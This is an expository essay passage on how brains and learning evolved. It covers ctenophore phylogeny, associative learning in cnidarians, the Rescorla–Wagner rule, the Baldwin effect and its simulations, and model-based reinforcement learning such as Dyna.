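In *Ancient gene linkages support ctenophores as sister to other animals*, Schultz, Haddock and colleagues (2023) looked instead at which genes share a chromosome, since this changes more slowly than the genes themselves. They found that comb jellies and single-celled relatives of animals share groupings that sponges, jellyfish and two-sided animals such as insects and humans lack. To rule out coincidence, the researchers shuffled the genes of every species at random and counted how often equally large groupings appeared. In *Sponges, ctenophores, and the statistical significance of syntenies*, Copley (2025) objects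 that animals inherited much of their gene order from common ancestors, so shuffling each species separately makes coincidences seem rarer than they are. He showed this with an invented species that was an exact copy of a real one. The copy added no evidence, yet it made the groupings look more significant. Under his own test, some of the groupings remain significant and others don't.

The case for sponges has had a worse setback. Jacob Steenwyk and Nicole King published a large study in its favour in November 2025, and *Science* retracted it three months later at their request. Thorp (2026), in *Retraction of Research Article “Integrative phylogenomics positions sponges at the root of the animal tree”*, explains that unequal numbers of sponges and comb jellies had biased one of the scores, and that the software had mishandled part of the analysis. Dunn, who found the errors with colleagues,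 says the corrected data strongly support comb jellies. Comb jellies now have somewhat better support, but few people in the field would consider the question settled.

The nerves of comb jellies are also unlike those of other animals. In *Syncytial nerve net in a ctenophore adds insights on the evolution*, Burkhardt, Colgren and colleagues (2023) used an electron microscope to reconstruct five neurons from the net under the skin of a young comb jelly. All five shared one continuous outer membrane, with no synapses between them. The net did form synapses with other cells, including those that beat the comb rows. The researchers concluded that the net's resemblance to the nerve nets of jellyfish might be only superficial, which would fit the two having evolved separately.

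*Syncytial nets vs. chemical signaling* cautions that these animals had just hatched and had only a few dozen neurons, so adults and other species may differ. Jokura and Jékely (2026), in *Revisiting nerve nets*, describe an inner nerve net in *Hydra*, a small freshwater relative of jellyfish. The net's 20 neurons also lack ordinary synapses, although they remain separate cells. Most biologists think that *Hydra*'s neurons and ours have a common origin, so a lack of synapses is poor evidence for a separate origin. The comb jelly's net could be an old design that changed a great deal.

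The dates conflict as well. *Independent origins of spicules reconcile paleontological and molecular evidence* (2026) puts the last common ancestor of all living animals at 617 to 606 million years ago. *In vivo replication of a fully functional nerve net* (2026) dates the split between two-sided animals and the group that includes jellyfish to more than 650 million years ago, which would be before that ancestor lived. No one can give a date much more precise than "roughly 600 million years ago". The number of times nervous systems evolved matters more to the larger question, because a step that happened twice is less likely to have been a fluke.

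### What the first neurons did

A single cell can sense and respond on its own, but a body made of thousands of cells has to make them act together, and most theories of the first neurons start from this problem. Jokura and Jékely sort the theories into two groups. In "wiring first" theories, sheets of cells that could contract already passed electrical signals to their neighbours, and some cells then specialised in signalling and grew extensions. Simulations by other researchers suggest that even short extensions growing in random directions would help a wave of contraction spread over a larger body. In "chemical first" theories, cells coordinated the body by releasing substances that drifted to other cells, and extensions evolved later to deliver the substances more precisely. Jokura and Jékely think both could be partly right. *Gastric pouches and the mucociliary sole* (2015) proposes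 that the first nerve net controlled creeping as an early animal grazed on mats of algae.

Learning plays no part in these theories. It may not require neurons. *On being a Hydra with, and without, a nervous system* cites reports of learning in bacteria, fungi and plants, although other biologists dispute the evidence that single cells can learn by association. Neurons probably spread because they coordinated movement, and their connections turned out to be easy to adjust through experience.

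### Learning from errors

The simplest kind of learning is habituation. A snail withdraws when someone taps its shell, but after many harmless taps it stops responding. Sensitisation is the opposite change, in which repeated stimulation makes an animal respond more strongly. Neither requires the animal to connect two events.

Classical and operant conditioning are both forms of associative learning. In classical conditioning, an animal learns that one event predicts another. Ivan Pavlov's dogs, for example, learned to salivate at a signal that regularly came before food. In operant conditioning, an animal learns what follows from its own actions, as when a rat presses a lever because doing so has produced food before.

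The psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published the best-known rule for classical conditioning in 1972. Let V be how strongly an animal expects a shock when it sees a light, on a scale from 0 to 1. After each trial, V changes by

ΔV = k(λ − V).

Here λ is 1 if the shock came and 0 if it did not, and k is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The difference λ − V is the prediction error. If k is 0.5 and a shock accompanies the light every time, the first four trials go as follows.

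| Trial | V before | Prediction error | Change in V | V after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0.9375 |

Most of the learning happens in the first few trials, while the shock is still a surprise. If the light then comes without a shock, the error is −0.9375 and V falls by half.

When several signals appear together, the rule subtracts their combined V from λ. Suppose the experimenter adds a tone after the fourth trial, so that light, tone and shock occur together. The light already predicts the shock almost perfectly, so the error is only 0.0625 and the tone gains about 0.03. If the experimenter had paired the tone alone with the shock, the tone would have gained 0.5 on its first trial. Leon Kamin had found this effect in rats in the late 1960s, and simply counting how often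 two events coincide cannot explain it. Rats that already feared one signal learned very little about another that he added to it, even though shocks followed both.

One known failure of the rule is that it treats an expectation that has fallen to zero as gone. An animal that has stopped responding often starts again after a day's rest, so some of the original learning must survive. The rule still describes learning from trial to trial well. In monkeys, Wolfram Schultz and colleagues found neurons that respond to unexpected juice, stop responding to the juice once a signal predicts it, and fire less when the predicted juice does not arrive.

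### Anemones and box jellyfish

Before 2023, there was little evidence that animals without a central brain could learn by association. *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?* (2021) concluded that cnidarians, the group that includes jellyfish, sea anemones and *Hydra*, had mostly not shown this ability. Two experiments published in 2023 provided stronger evidence of such learning.

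Botton-Amiot, Martinez and Sprecher (2023), in *Associative learning in the cnidarian Nematostella vectensis*, trained small sea anemones that have no eyes but respond to light. One group received a light and a weak electric shock together 20 times in 50 minutes. The shock makes an anemone pull in its mouth and tentacles. Ten minutes after the training, the researchers turned on the light by itself for a minute, and 72% of this group pulled in. So did 30% of the anemones that had received the same number of lights and shocks at separate times, 11% of those trained with light alone, and 8% of those trained with shocks alone.

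The 30% figure is the important comparison because those animals had received just as many shocks, which might have made them generally jumpy. Each group had only 36 animals, so the researchers repeated the experiment with more than 80 in each of the two main groups and measured them with software. The software counted only contractions of more than 10% of body length, and the figures fell to 49% and 24%. The difference remained, so it does not depend on a human scorer's judgement. How long the memory lasts is unknown.

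Jan Bielecki, Anders Garm and colleagues studied the Caribbean box jellyfish, which is about a centimetre wide and hunts among mangrove roots. It has 24 eyes and four small nerve centres. The University of Copenhagen's *Jellyfish are smarter than you think* (2023) gives it "a mere one thousand nerve cells", but each centre has about that many. The jellyfish judges its distance from a root by how dark the root looks against the water. Rain, algae and waves change how dark a root looks from a given distance, so the jellyfish has to relearn this each day.

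The researchers put the jellyfish in a round tank with grey and white stripes on the wall. The faint stripes looked like distant roots, and at first the animals often bumped into the wall. Popular Science's *These 24-eyed jellyfish learn from their mistakes* reports that over 7.5 minutes they increased their average distance from the wall by about 50%, halved their contacts with it and made four times as many successful turns. Garm says in Nautilus' *How to learn without a brain* that three to five collisions were enough for the jellyfish to learn. According to Freethink's *Jellyfish surprise scientists by learning without a brain*, the animals avoided the wall altogether when the stripes were black and white, and kept hitting it when it was plain grey.

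The test in the plain grey tank shows that the jellyfish needed something to see, but collisions might still have made them turn away from anything visible, which would be sensitisation. A further experiment makes that unlikely. The researchers removed a nerve centre, showed it moving bars, and gave it weak electrical pulses in place of collisions. Advanced Science News' *Box jellyfish show surprising ability to learn without a brain* reports that after five training sessions, the centre responded to bars it had previously ignored, but that nothing changed when the bars and pulses came separately. The learning therefore takes place in the nerve centre, which has about a thousand neurons. *Associative learning* (2023), a commentary in the journal that published the study, classes the result as operant conditioning, which nobody had convincingly shown in a cnidarian before.

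### Learning and the Cambrian explosion

Most of the major animal groups appear in the fossil record within a few tens of millions of years of the start of the Cambrian period, about 539 million years ago. In 2010, Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka proposed that associative learning was one of the causes of this diversification. An animal that can learn about new foods and places can take up new ways of life, and selection then favours different bodies. Predators that learn also put pressure on prey to evolve better defences or to learn themselves, which leads to an arms race.

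In later work they emphasised an open-ended form of learning, which they call unlimited associative learning. An animal with this ability can learn about combinations of features it has never met, connect events separated in time, and build on what it has learned to learn something else. A bee shows part of this ability when it learns to visit flowers that have both a particular colour and a particular scent, but not flowers with only one of them.

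The proposal is plausible but hard to test, because fossils can preserve the outline of a brain but not what the animal learned. Ginsburg and Jablonka find good evidence of open-ended learning only in vertebrates, some arthropods and cephalopods such as octopuses, and they think cephalopods acquired it much later. Yet many other groups diversified in the Cambrian, including some that hardly move. The arms race could explain this if a few predators that could learn changed conditions for other animals. But rising oxygen, the evolution of eyes and the evolution of predation are rival explanations. Diversification could also have led to learning, since animals with eyes, legs and predators have more to learn about.

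The 2023 experiments raise a timing problem. If anemones, jellyfish and humans inherited associative learning from a common ancestor, it existed tens of millions of years before the Cambrian explosion. In that case, either it needed something else to have much effect, or only the open-ended form mattered. Botton-Amiot and colleagues also acknowledge that cnidarians may have evolved associative learning independently, in which case their ability to learn this way is little evidence of how old it is in other animals.

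### When learning pays

An animal that relies on learning makes mistakes before it has learned, and it has to build and feed the tissue that learns. When the best behaviour never changes, selection can make it innate, so individuals do not have to learn it.

The biologist David Stephens showed in 1991 that learning requires an environment that changes between generations but stays predictable within a lifetime. The common explanation, that animals learn because their environments change, covers only the first condition. If the environment also changed from minute to minute, experience would be useless. The box jellyfish meets both conditions on a shorter timescale. An inherited rule about contrast would be wrong on many days, but what the animal learns in the first few minutes of a hunt stays true for the rest of it.

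Suppose there are two options, and the same one is best in a fraction p of generations. An animal with a fixed preference for that option is right with probability p. An animal that follows its own experience is right with probability r, the chance that its experience indicates the better option. Leaving aside the drawbacks of learning, it is better than a fixed preference when r is greater than p. If experience is right 70% of the time, learning is better when each option is best in half of all generations, but worse when one of them is best in 90%. More experience helps, provided the environment stays the same in the meantime. An animal that goes with the majority of three independent experiences, each 70% reliable, is right 78% of the time.

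Aimee Dunlap and Stephens tested this idea on fruit flies in 2009. The flies chose where to lay eggs after encountering the options, one of which was marked with bitter quinine. The researchers decided which eggs would found the next generation, so they could separately control how often the same option was best and how reliably the quinine indicated the best option. After 30 generations, flies had become better learners under some patterns of change and worse under others, broadly as the model predicted.

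In a second experiment, published in 2014, they reliably paired quinine with either colour or smell. After 40 generations, flies from populations where only smell had been reliable learned about smell faster and about colour more slowly. Selection had changed what the flies learned easily, as well as how much they learned.

### Seconds against generations

The usual argument that brains are faster than evolution starts by comparing how long one trial takes. A person can try something and see the result in a second or so, while a human generation takes about 25 years, or 790 million seconds.

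Estimates in bits show a similar gap. In 1986, the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated from tests of memory for text, pictures and other material that people add about 2 bits per second to long-term memory. More recently, Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister put the information rate of human behaviour at about 10 bits per second. A fast typist, for example, types about ten characters per second, and each character of English carries about one bit because the earlier letters make it partly predictable.

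Learning at 2 bits per second over a 25-year generation yields about 1.6 billion bits, and learning at 10 bits per second yields 7.9 billion. If natural selection gains one bit per generation, learning is between 1 billion and 10 billion times faster, even after subtracting a third of the time for sleep.

This ratio is nearly meaningless, mainly because the bits measure different things. Landauer's figure covers anything a person can later remember, including the tune of an advertisement. Zheng and Meister's figure covers actions, and a typist who copies a page at 10 bits per second may learn nothing from it. Selection's bits measure how improbable its results would be by chance. Kimura put the total for animals since the start of the Cambrian, half a billion years ago, at about 100 million bits, and Landauer estimated that an adult's memory holds about a billion by middle age. Nobody could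 design an eye from what a middle-aged person remembers, even though that person's total is ten times selection's.

The comparison of trial lengths also leaves out how many trials happen at once. About four people are born every second, so selection has many trials to act on. The limit of one bit per generation also does not hold in general. If a sexual population could gain the 600 bits per generation that Hledík and colleagues allow in one of their examples, the figure of 1.6 billion would fall to about 2.6 million.

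The anemones allow a fairer comparison. Hledík and colleagues measure what selection has achieved by comparing outcomes with and without it, and the same formula works for training. Raising the chance of pulling in from 30% to 72% is a gain of about 0.54 bits, and the software's figures of 24% and 49% give 0.21 bits. The training took 50 minutes. If a generation of these anemones takes three months in the laboratory, and selection gains one bit in that time, learning was between 550 and 1,400 times faster. That is a large advantage, but far less than a billionfold. It would also shrink quickly if training continued, because an anemone that already expects the shock has little more to learn from it.

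### A small genome and a large brain

The human genome is too small to list every connection in the brain, so it must instead contain compact rules for growing them. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador pointed out in 2019 that a human brain has about 100 billion neurons and at least 100 trillion synapses. Identifying one neuron among 100 billion takes about 37 bits, so a complete list of connections would need about 3.7 × 10^15 bits. The genome can hold only about 6 billion bits, roughly 600,000 times too few, a limit Zador calls the genomic bottleneck.

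Zador argues that animals owe much of their ability to the compact wiring rules in their genomes rather than to learning. Many animals can do complicated things soon after birth, before they could have learned them, so these rules must be very good. Chance during growth can also determine connections that neither genes nor experience specify. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, and its genome has far more than enough room to list them all. Even so, Daniel Witvliet and colleagues found in 2021 that genetically identical worms differ in many of their connections.

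Zador, Sergey Shuvaev and colleagues tested the idea in 2024 on artificial neural networks, which are programs with adjustable connection strengths. They trained networks on tasks such as recognising images, and used much smaller networks to generate the connection strengths. This compressed the description of the connections, in some cases by a factor of hundreds or more, and networks built from it could perform nearly as well as fully trained ones before any training of their own. The experiment shows that a small genome could hold useful wiring, but not that natural selection would produce it, because the smaller networks came from ordinary training.

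Estimating storage capacity from the number of synapses also exaggerates the difference between how much information people get from genes and from experience. Landauer's estimate of a billion bits is only about two and a half times the 390 million bits (49 megabytes) that selection seems to protect in the human genome. Both numbers are rough, and Peck and Waxman explain why the genome figure may not measure accumulated design at all.

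### A slow loop around a fast one

Despite this speed, Yudkowsky's *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* calls animal brains "pieces but not players" in the history of optimisation. His main reason, as with the cat, is that what they learn dies with them. Some young animals preserve part of this learning by copying their elders, but in most species little builds up from one generation to the next. The ability to learn does build up, because genes carry it. James Mark Baldwin proposed in the 1890s that learning also guides later genetic change, which would give brains a larger role than Yudkowsky allows.

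In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern describes natural selection as an outer loop and learning within one lifetime as an inner loop. The outer loop is slow and wasteful, but it selects directly for survival and reproduction. It shapes the inner loop, which learns much faster from signals that usually, but not always, track survival, such as pain or the taste of sugar.

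The outer loop is slow partly because its feedback carries so little information. Gwern compares it to a business whose owner makes millions of decisions and finds out only whether the business goes bankrupt, so the owner cannot tell which decisions were bad. The inner loop gets feedback much more often, and sooner after the action responsible. But the gain from using feedback better can be modest. Gwern cites a 2017 comparison on computer tasks in which learning methods that adjusted a network's connections individually needed 3 to 10 times fewer trials than a method that only varied whole networks and favoured those that scored well. The advantage was larger on harder tasks. Much of the speed of animal learning must therefore come from short trials.

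Gwern's clearest example is a program that played capture the flag in teams. Each player learned during matches from points for events such as capturing a flag, but it could earn points in ways that lost the match. The researchers therefore kept a population of 30 players and, after each set of matches, replaced those that won less often with altered copies of those that won more often. Some of the alterations changed how many points a player received for each event, so selection changed what later players learned to pursue.

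Animals have the same weakness. In 1965, Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy gave rats a short period each day in which they could press one lever for food or another for electrical stimulation of the brain. Some rats chose the stimulation so often that they starved. Their learning still worked, but the signal they learned from was no longer tied to staying alive, so learning from it could not correct their behavior.

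Selection can correct such errors only in later generations, and only if animals differ in ways that their offspring inherit. In an experiment by Dunlap and Stephens, a fly that trusted a misleading colour laid its eggs in the wrong place and could not learn of the mistake, because the researchers discarded the eggs afterwards. After 40 generations, selection had made its population pay less attention to colour.

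## Whether learning speeds up natural selection

Animals can learn a good behaviour much faster than natural selection can produce it, but this doesn't necessarily make selection faster. If it does, brains are, like sex, one of the rare changes to how evolution works, rather than a faster search running alongside it. In theory, a learned behaviour could either help selection find genes for that behaviour or make those genes unnecessary.

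### The Baldwin effect

In 1896, many biologists still believed that animals pass on traits they acquire during life. That year, Baldwin, Conwy Lloyd Morgan and Henry Osborn each proposed that learned behaviour could become innate without such inheritance.

Suppose gulls settle on a coast where the main food is mussels, which they can open only by dropping them on rocks. Gulls that can learn the trick survive, and the others starve. Among the learners, some have genes that make them slightly more likely to drop things in flight. These gulls discover the trick sooner and raise more chicks, so the genes spread. If new genetic variants keep strengthening the tendency, young gulls may eventually drop mussels without having to learn how.

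In this example, practice never changes a gull's genes, so the chick of an expert starts no better than the chick of a beginner with the same genes. Learning affects only which gulls become parents. Turney explains in *How to Shift Bias* that learning makes a partial instinct useful, which lets selection improve it, and that the drawbacks of learning then favour gulls that need less of it.

Learning does have disadvantages, at least in fruit flies. Kawecki's *Evolutionary Ecology of Learning* reports that flies bred to learn better had larvae that competed less well for scarce food. When raised with a standard rival strain, these larvae made up about 55% of the survivors, compared with about 80% for larvae of ordinary flies. But this disadvantage comes from having the ability to learn. A gull that drops mussels by instinct still needs that ability for other things, so instinct may save it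 only the time and mistakes of practice.

### Twenty genes and a thousand guesses

The gull story doesn't show how large the effect could be. In *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, the computer scientists Hinton and Nowlan (1987) simulated 1,000 organisms, each with 20 genes that control 20 connections in a small neural network. Each gene comes in three variants, or alleles: 1 makes the connection, 0 leaves it out, and ? leaves the choice to learning. The network is useful only when all 20 connections are right, which is one setting in 2^20, or about a million. Without learning, an organism with 19 correct connections therefore does no better than one with none. In the first generation, each gene has a 25% chance of being 1, a 25% chance of being 0 and a 50% chance of being ?.

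Each organism has up to 1,000 learning trials. In each trial it sets its ? connections at random, and it stops if the network works. Its fitness is

F = 1 + 19(1000 − i)/1000,

where i is the number of trials it used. An organism born with all 20 genes correct needs no trials and scores 20. One that succeeds on trial 500 scores 10.5, and one that never succeeds scores 1. A single 0 guarantees failure. Fitter organisms are more likely to become parents, and each offspring takes the first part of its genes from one parent and the rest from the other. It inherits any ? alleles as they were, without the settings that its parents discovered.

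*The Puzzle of the Persistent Question Marks* (Harvey, 1993) calculates the expected fitness of organisms with no 0s. The last column shows what happens if the same genes are fixed in the wrong position instead.

| Number of ? genes, with the rest correct | Expected fitness with learning | Fitness if those genes are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 20 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 1 |
| 8 | 15.2 | 1 |
| 10 | 7.9 | 1 |
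| 12 | 3.1 | 1 |
| 15 | 1.3 | 1 |

Learning lets fitness rise gradually toward the best setting, which would otherwise be an isolated peak. Selection has enough to start with in the first generation, even though only about three of the 1,000 organisms have no 0s, and a typical one of these has 13 learnable genes and an 11% chance of success. Harvey found that very fit organisms usually appear between generations 5 and 15, and that within about ten more generations at least half of all the genes in the population typically come from the first of these organisms. Turney points out that without learning, 50 generations of 1,000 organisms could test at most 50,000 of the million settings.

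The 0s soon disappeared from the population, but in Hinton and Nowlan's graph ?s still made up about 45% of all alleles after 50 generations. Hinton and Nowlan attributed this to weak selection, since an organism with only a few ?s finds the right settings almost at once. Replacing the last ? with a 1 raises fitness by just 0.2%. Harvey ran the simulation 20 times for 500 generations and found that between 6% and 20% of alleles were still ?s. The first very fit organism had spread the mixture of 1s and ?s it happened to carry, and much of the change after that was due to chance. In 19 of the 20 runs, at least one position ended up with a ? in every organism. The model has no mutation, so those connections could never become innate.

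### How much of the speed comes from learning

The disappearance of the 0s shows that selection favours learning in this model. Fontanari and Santos (2017) argue in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect* that the Baldwin effect also requires the ?s to disappear. They ran the simulation many times, stopping each run when the population was uniform or the correct genotype had become impossible. All 20 genes became innately correct in 16.7% of runs, after an average of 2,026 generations. Without the benefit of learning, this happened in about one run in ten million.

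Most of this apparent million-fold advantage for learning depends on the starting population. Without learning, a ? is as useless as a 0, so only a quarter of the alleles in the comparison were useful. Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari (2014), in *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution*, instead started non-learners with equal numbers of 1s and 0s. These populations became innately correct in 17.2% of runs, about as often as the learners did, and more than ten times faster, after an average of 174 generations.

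Hinton and Nowlan reported that evolution never solved the problem without learning. They thought that even if a perfect organism appeared, mating would break up its genes before they could spread. Santos and colleagues showed that this was wrong. When a perfect organism mates with a random partner, it passes on the full set of genes about one time in 19, because the cut between the two parents' genes sometimes falls near the end. Its fitness of 20 gives it enough matings to leave about two perfect offspring on average.

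Learning brings the useful behaviour sooner. A population of 1,000 non-learners produces a perfect organism only about once in 1,000 generations, and many populations lose one of the necessary alleles by chance before then. Santos and colleagues estimate that it takes about 100,000 non-learners to match the speed of 1,000 learners with 1,000 trials each. By that measure, ten learning trials are worth one additional organism, which favours learning if a trial takes seconds and an organism takes weeks to grow. According to Morgan and colleagues' (2020) summary of later theory, flexible behaviour makes useful traits first appear sooner but slows their genetic fixation, the step that would make them innate.

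Which starting population is more realistic depends on the trait. Alleles for a new and complicated instinct would probably be rare at first, which favours learning. But the model also needs a behaviour that is worthless until it is complete, and Fontanari and Santos doubt that such behaviours exist in nature. Hinton and Nowlan conceded that their result would hardly interest biologists who think that most designs can improve in small useful steps. Worden and MacKay disagreed about much the same point when they argued over the speed limit of selection. Ancel (2000), in *Undermining the Baldwin expediting effect*, objects that the models in which flexibility speeds up evolution all assume this extreme case, where one outcome is good and all others are equally bad.

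### When learning hides genes

If all the gulls learned to open mussels within a minute of trying, a gull with the helpful genes would raise hardly any more chicks than one without them, so selection would have little effect on those genes. Biologists call this the hiding effect, and *Model of Interaction between Learning and Evolution* (2014) credits Giles Mayley with showing in 1997 that it occurs when learning is strong enough.

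A simple condition separates the two cases. When two types compete, the speed at which type A replaces type B depends on the ratio of their offspring, a/b. Suppose that learning multiplies A's offspring by g_A and B's by g_B. The ratio becomes

(a/b) × (g_A/g_B).

If A is the genetically better type, learning speeds up selection when A's proportional gain from learning, g_A, is larger than B's, g_B, and slows it down when g_A is smaller. For example, if learning gives every animal one extra offspring, parents that would have had one and two offspring now have two and three, so the better type's advantage falls from 100% to 50%.

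In *The Influence of Learning on Evolution*, Paenke, Kawecki and Sendhoff (2009) proved a general result about when learning speeds up evolution. Let x be an animal's inherited starting point, f(x) its fitness without learning and f_l(x) its fitness with learning. Their gain function is g(x) = f_l(x)/f(x). Learning speeds up evolution if g rises towards the fitter genotypes throughout the population, and slows it down if g falls.

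Learning can speed up selection in Hinton and Nowlan's model. Without learning, an organism with five unfinished connections and one with ten both have a fitness of 1, so selection favors neither. With learning, their fitnesses are 19.4 and 7.9. If they were two competing types that bred true, the fitter type would go from 1% of the population to 99% in about ten generations.

Learning can slow natural selection, as it does in Daniel Papaj's model of insects that must switch to a new host plant. An insect's response to the plant starts at an inherited value x between 0 and 1, where 1 is best, and moves towards 1 as the insect learns. Fitness is 1 − (1 − z)², where z is the average response over the insect's life. Without learning, z equals x, so insects that start at 0.2 and 0.6 have fitnesses of 0.36 and 0.84. With 100 learning trials at a rate of 0.06, their fitnesses are 0.982 and 0.996.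 Learning therefore reduces the better genotype's advantage from 133% to 1.4%, and that genotype takes about 685 generations instead of 11 to rise from 1% to 99% of the population.

The condition applies only to a population climbing a single slope. When a better design lies beyond a valley of worse ones, hiding genetic differences from selection can even help the population reach it. Paenke and colleagues point out that when learning weakens the selection holding a population at a mediocre peak, the population is more likely to drift away and find a higher one.

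The amount of learning matters too. In *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks*, Keesing and Stork (1990) evolved networks to recognise patterns and found that genes improved fastest with an intermediate amount of learning. For Hinton and Nowlan's model, Fontanari and Santos's formula gives about 256 as the best number of trials, well below the 1,000 the model allowed. Yet when individuals could inherit different trial limits, selection favoured high ones, because each organism does better if it can learn more. Selection does not adjust learning to the amount that would be best for later evolution, just as it does not favour a gene for its benefits to distant descendants.

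What animals learn may also matter. In *How intelligence can change the course of evolution* (2017), simulated foragers evolved their inherited aptitude faster when they could learn which actions to take, but more slowly when they could also learn the skill itself. *Phenotypic Plasticity and Selection* reports mixed results from models like Hinton and Nowlan's, and mostly slower evolution in Ancel's simulations. The theory gives no reason to expect brains to speed up selection in general.

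### Oranges and pineapples

Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki published the first direct experimental test in 2004. They let fruit flies choose between orange and pineapple as a place to lay eggs, and bred each generation only from eggs laid on one of the fruits. Some populations first spent three hours with both fruits while the fruit not used for breeding contained bitter quinine, so that the flies could learn to avoid it. The researchers then replaced both with fresh fruit and collected the eggs. After 23 generations, they measured the flies' innate preferences without quinine.

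| Fruit that selection favoured | Preference at the start | After 23 generations without learning | After 23 generations with learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pineapple | 42% | 48% | 55% |
| Orange | 58% | 72% | 66% |

Learning roughly doubled the speed of evolution towards pineapple and almost halved it towards orange. Both effects are tiny compared with the difference in length between a learning trial and a generation.

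Kawecki suggests that the starting preferences explain the difference. Flies that strongly prefer the wrong fruit seldom try the right one, so they learn little, and flies that already prefer the right one have little left to learn. Flies with preferences in between learn most. If so, learning helps the better genotypes more when the population starts out preferring the wrong fruit, and helps the worse ones more when it starts out preferring the right fruit. Paenke and colleagues reproduced the pattern with simulated flies, but they built this relationship between preference and learning into the simulation, so the match shows only that the explanation could work. Kawecki calls it a hypothesis and does not rule out others.

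The fly experiment is good evidence that learning can speed up or slow down selection. It is much weaker evidence for Baldwin's full account, because it shifted an existing preference and did not turn a new learned skill into an instinct. This may be why Kawecki describes the experiment as the first direct demonstration of the Baldwin effect, while Santos and colleagues wrote several years later that there seemed to be no clear empirical evidence for it. Paenke and colleagues use the name for any influence of learning on the speed of evolution, whereas Santos and colleagues reserve it for cases in which flexibility first lets a population establish itself and genetic changes later replace that flexibility.

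### Behaviour in wild populations

A well-known case in birds does not meet that stricter standard. Pamela Yeh and Trevor Price argued that dark-eyed juncos colonised coastal California partly by changing their breeding season. Santos and colleagues accept that this flexibility may have helped, but object that nobody showed that the new season had become genetic. *How Learning Affects Evolution* (2022) gives a more optimistic assessment, reporting that evidence has built up quickly over two decades, though it counts wider effects, such as animals changing the environment in which selection acts on them.

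Crickets on the Hawaiian island of Kauai offer a clearer example of behaviour helping a gene to spread. Marlene Zuk and colleagues reported in 2006 that a mutation that silences males had spread to more than 90% of them in fewer than 20 generations. Silence protects males from a parasitic fly that hunts by sound, but it also prevents them from calling females. Silent males can still mate by waiting near a singer and intercepting the females he attracts. Nathan Bailey and colleagues found in 2010 that males raised without hearing song are more likely to use this tactic, so it would have become more common as the mutation spread and the island grew quieter. The tactic did not become innate, however, so this is not an example of Baldwin's second step.

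Behaviour can also delay genetic change by keeping an animal's conditions constant, which biologists call the Bogert effect. In 2018, Martha Muñoz and Jonathan Losos described lizards on Hispaniola in which one habit seems to have slowed the evolution of some traits and sped up that of others. High in the mountains, the lizards perch on sun-warmed boulders instead of trees. This keeps them warm by day, and their preferred body temperature and tolerance of heat have evolved little. Their tolerance of cold has evolved, because they cannot bask on cold nights. Their skulls and legs have also changed shape to suit life on rocks. Muñoz and Losos inferred this by comparing populations. The lizards may choose boulders by instinct, so the case shows that behaviour can affect selection but doesn't show that learning was involved.

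## Brains that test actions on an internal model

The flies in Mery and Kawecki's experiment had to taste quinine before they could learn to avoid it. Quinine is only bitter, but if the wrong fruit had contained a fast poison, every fly that sampled it would have died, and the ability to learn would have been useless. An animal that can predict results with an internal model can sometimes reject a fatal action without taking it.

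### Dennett's ladder

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1994), in *The Role of Language in Intelligence*, described four kinds of creature that all generate variants and keep the good ones:

- Darwinian creatures have fixed designs. Mutation and recombination produce the variants, and the world eliminates the bad ones.
- Skinnerian creatures vary their actions during life and repeat those that bring a reward. Dennett named them after the psychologist B. F. Skinner.
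- Popperian creatures try actions on an internal model and carry out only the ones that do well there.
- Gregorian creatures improve their models with tools and words that others designed. The name comes from the psychologist Richard Gregory.

Each kind is a subset of the one before it, so a person belongs to all four. The third is named for the philosopher Karl Popper, who wrote that this ability "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead". A creature that is only Skinnerian has to test an idea by acting on it, so its first attempt can kill it.

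Dennett points out that an internal model is worthless unless it contains a lot of information about the world. Actions that do well in the model only have to do well in reality more often than not, so the model need not be a copy of the world. An imagined stove, for example, does not have to be hot.

Impressive behaviour is poor evidence that an animal has an internal model. Beavers build dams that look planned, but when the researcher Wilsson played them recordings of running water, they plastered the loudspeakers with mud. Dennett concludes that the way to tell whether an animal plans or follows well-designed routines is to give it a problem that its ancestors never met.

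Dennett called his scheme "outrageously oversimplified", but developed it in two books, *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* and *Kinds of Minds* (Godfrey-Smith, 2025, *Towers and Trees*). In a reply to a critic, Dennett (2019) admitted that he had skimped on explaining how a Skinnerian creature could evolve into a Popperian one. Computer science suggests some intermediate stages.

### Stored values and stored models

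Reinforcement learning is the branch of computer science that studies programs that learn from rewards. A model-free learner stores a value for each action in each situation. Let Q(s, a) be the value of action a in situation s. If the action brings a reward r and leads to situation s′, the learner changes the value by

ΔQ(s, a) = k[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

This is the Rescorla–Wagner rule with one addition. The term max Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best action available in the new situation, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Value therefore spreads backwards from the food to the turns that lead to it. The learner chooses an action just by comparing the stored values.

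A model-based learner stores what each action leads to, and searches through possible sequences of actions when it has to choose. Suppose a rat knows two routes to food and finds the shorter one flooded. A model-based rat can work out at once that it should take the other route, even from a starting point where it has always taken the flooded one. A model-free rat has to walk to the flood several times before the value it has stored for its first turn falls enough for it to switch routes. A learner with a model needs less experience, but it must compute more, and the errors in its model accumulate (Menezes, Zeng and Cheng, 2026, *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*).

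The computer scientist Richard Sutton combined the two methods in 1990 in a program called Dyna. After each real step, Dyna updates the value of the action it took and records the result in its model. It then picks some situations it has been in before and actions it took there, looks up the results in the model, and updates the values as if it had just experienced them again. In a textbook example by Sutton and Andrew Barto, the program needed about 25 runs through a small maze to find a near-optimal path without simulated steps, about five runs with five simulated steps after each real one, and three runs with 50.

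Dyna does not have to search its model when it chooses an action, because it can use stored values that practice on the model has already improved. Animals could therefore have first evolved the ability to replay old experiences, which improves their habits, and only later the ability to compare possible futures when making a choice. Practice on a model can also entrench a mistake. In another of Sutton and Barto's mazes, a shortcut opened after Dyna had learned a longer path, and the basic version never found it because its model still had a wall there.

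### A thousand routes

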